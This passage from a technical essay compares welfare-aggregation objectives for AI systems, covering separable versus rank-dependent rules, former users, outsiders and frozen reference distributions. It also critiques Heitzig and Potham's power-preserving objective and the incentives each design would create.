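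As we saw, both kinds of rule may need a record of what current users have already received, but they differ in whether they need records of users who have left. Suppose the two people at 100 are former users, and the objective covers everyone the system has ever served. The ordinary Gini ranks plan Q higher if the operator keeps their totals and plan P higher if the operator deletes them, although nobody's life has changed. The sum of logarithms ranks plan P higher either way, so a system that uses it doesn't need records of anyone it can no longer affect.

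The rank-dependent rule would need only a table of how many former users ended at each level, not their identities, which reduces the privacy problem. But the operator would have to keep that table for as long as the system runs, and each new group of former users would change the weights of current users. If 50 former users ended at 100, A's weight is 103 and B's is 101, so the rule gives A hardly any priority. If they ended at 40 instead, the weights are 103 and 1. Two systems with identical current users and options could therefore make different choices because one had been running longer.

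Dropping former users from the objective is safe only if they left for reasons unrelated to the system's choices. Suppose a service treats its worst-off users so badly that they quit. If the objective is the average of g(w) over current users, their departure raises the score. The system's choices affect these people, so separability does not justify dropping them. The register should keep anyone whose level still depends on what the system does, including whether it drives them away.

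### Freezing the reference distribution

A developer who wants rank weights without the record-keeping can choose a permanent reference distribution, perhaps taken from a census, and weight each person by where her level falls in it. The weights then form a fixed curve g, as they did with large background populations, so new enrolments, departures and changes in other people's levels no longer affect the choice between plans.

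The designer still has to choose the distribution. With the ordinary Gini, the two plans compare as follows.

| Reference distribution | g(w) | Plan P adds | Plan Q adds | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 2w − w²/100 | 9.24 | 8.71 | P |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 200 | 2w − w²/200 | 10.62 | 17.36 | Q |

So choosing a curve, once and in public, replaces choosing a register. The curve is easier to oversee than a register that changes every day, because critics can examine it before the system runs and nobody can alter it by signing people up.

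The drawback is that if living standards rise, someone in the middle of the frozen distribution may now be among the worst off, but her weight will not go up. A more awkward problem is that the ordinary Gini gives no weight to gains above 100, because nobody in the first distribution is above that level. Raising someone from 100 to 120 would add nothing, which violates Pareto. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight above zero.

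Updating the distribution every few years would keep the weights closer to the facts, but unaffected people would matter again at each update. A project worth starting under one curve might not be worth finishing under the next. People could try to time decisions to fall just before or after an update. If the system's choices affect the next census, the system could influence the standard later used to evaluate it. Having someone other than the system's operator update the distribution on a fixed schedule would reduce these risks but not remove them.

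### People outside the scope

Separability lets a system ignore people it doesn't affect, but not everyone outside its service. Suppose plan P uses water from a source that the district shares with its neighbour, and C, who lives in the neighbouring district, falls from 15 to 11. Plan P adds 0.262 to the sum of logarithms for A but subtracts 0.310 for C, so it is worse than doing nothing, yet a system with only A and B on its register would still choose it.

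For a separable objective, the list of people to consider should include everyone the options affect. Adding anyone else never changes how the objective ranks the options, even if the list grows to include the whole world. Who belongs on the list therefore depends on what the system does, which developers can at least investigate. For a rank-dependent objective, a complete list of affected people is not enough.

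Such a list may be long, because the argument covers only people who are sure to be unaffected. A large system has small effects on prices, traffic or energy use, so there may be few such people. Leaving out one person with a tiny loss causes only a tiny error under a separable rule, but these errors add up. If plan P lowered each of 10,000 outsiders from level 50 by a hundredth of a unit, the sum of logarithms would fall by about 2, nearly eight times what A's gain adds.

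### The need for absolute levels

The sum of logarithms also depends on how well off A and B are in absolute terms. If a developer measures well-being by a reward signal whose zero is arbitrary, adding 100 to every level should make no difference. But A would then go from 120 to 126 and B from 160 to 173, and the sum of logarithms would rank plan Q higher, by 0.078 to 0.049. With only A and B on the register, the ordinary Gini still ranks plan P higher, by 18 to 13.

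The developer therefore has to choose which information to rely on. A separable objective requires the more informative scale, but only for the people affected, while a rank-dependent objective requires knowing where those people rank among everyone on the register.

The frozen distribution also needs the more informative scale, even though it starts from ranks. To find the weight of someone at level 60 today, we must know that 60 means the same as it did at the time of the census.

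### An objective based on human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), an AI safety proposal, deals with this by building an absolute scale. It proposes that AI systems preserve and share out people's power, meaning their capability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The system doesn't need information about anyone's actual goals. For each possible goal, it estimates the chance that a person would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay, and then combines these estimates into one number, measured in bits. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals she picks has 1 bit of power, and someone who can do the same with 16 goals has 4 bits.

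If I₁, …, Iₙ are the power of n people, their present aggregate power is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where ξ is above zero and sets the priority for people with little power. The outer logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so this is a prioritarian sum with power in place of well-being. For someone who is sure of achieving any one of k goals, the term with ξ = 1 is 1/k. The ranking is then the one we get from −1/w, if w stands for the number of goals.

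Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Their independence axiom is separability applied to power. Together with anonymity, continuity and a form of Pareto, it implies that the objective applies the same function to each person's power and sums the results. They also require that discounting everyone's chances by the same factor never changes the ranking. On their logarithmic scale, this discounting adds the same number to everybody's power, so the function has to be a straight line or an exponential. Pigou-Dalton then leaves only the exponential that favours people with less power, which is the Kolm-Pollak form. The generalized Gini also satisfies the discounting condition and Pigou-Dalton, but independence excludes it.

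Heitzig and Potham choose strong priority because their main worry is that AI could leave people without power. Under a further axiom, some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power. With ξ = 1, if everyone starts at 1 bit, taking away one person's last bit is worse than doing nothing, however much power one other person gains. Gains to two others can make up for it, for instance if each of them ends above 2 bits. With ξ = 3, even gains to seven others can't. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

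### How time brings unaffected people back

The independence axiom covers power at a single moment. To get a long-term score, Heitzig and Potham add up discounted values of 2^(−ηP) over time, raise the total to the power ρ, average over possible futures and take minus the logarithm. η controls how strongly the score penalizes uneven power over time, and ρ controls how strongly it penalizes uncertainty. The formulas imply that unaffected people are guaranteed to cancel out only if both parameters equal 1.

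This example has two periods, no discounting or uncertainty, ξ = 1 and η = 2. A steady option lets A choose among 6 goals in each period, while an uneven option lets her choose among 4 in the first and 16 in the second. The table gives the sum of 2^(−ηP) over the two periods, where lower is better.

| Other people | Steady option | Uneven option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.066 | Steady |
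| One unaffected person with 8 goals | 0.170 | 0.176 | Steady |
| One unaffected person with 2 goals | 0.889 | 0.879 | Uneven |

With η = 1, the uneven option is better in all three cases.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power across her own future before adding across people. This keeps the terms for different people separate whatever the values of η and ρ, so unaffected people cancel out again. They prefer to combine people first because that order gives a measure of humanity's present power, which they can use as a reward signal in training, and because it is common in the economics of growth and climate. These practical reasons are reasonable, but they don't concern unaffected people, and a developer who wants a limited scope has a reason to prefer the alternative.

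Neither order requires a memory of former users, because both count only present and future power. But the formula gives a lower score whenever the register gets longer, because every person adds a positive term inside the logarithm. With ξ = 1, aggregate power is 1 for one person with 1 bit and 0 for two such people. In population ethics terms, the critical level is infinite. A system that could remove people from its register, or influence how many people there are, would score better with fewer of them. This question arises with just two people, although Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to arise in very large settings.

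They also suggest using aggregate power as a limit on a system that otherwise serves one person. An action would be permissible only if it kept expected long-term power at least as high as it would be if present aggregate power continued. A district's system could similarly pursue a narrow objective under a much wider constraint that protects outsiders.

But separability keeps unaffected people from influencing only comparisons between options, and this limit compares an option with the present. Suppose A can choose among 4 goals and a remote person among 2, and the remote person will soon have 4 whatever the system does. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the system could permanently cut A's goals from 4 to 2 and still meet the limit, because the remote person's gain offsets A's loss. Comparing each action with what would happen if the system did nothing would prevent this, since the remote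 person's gain would then appear on both sides of the comparison.
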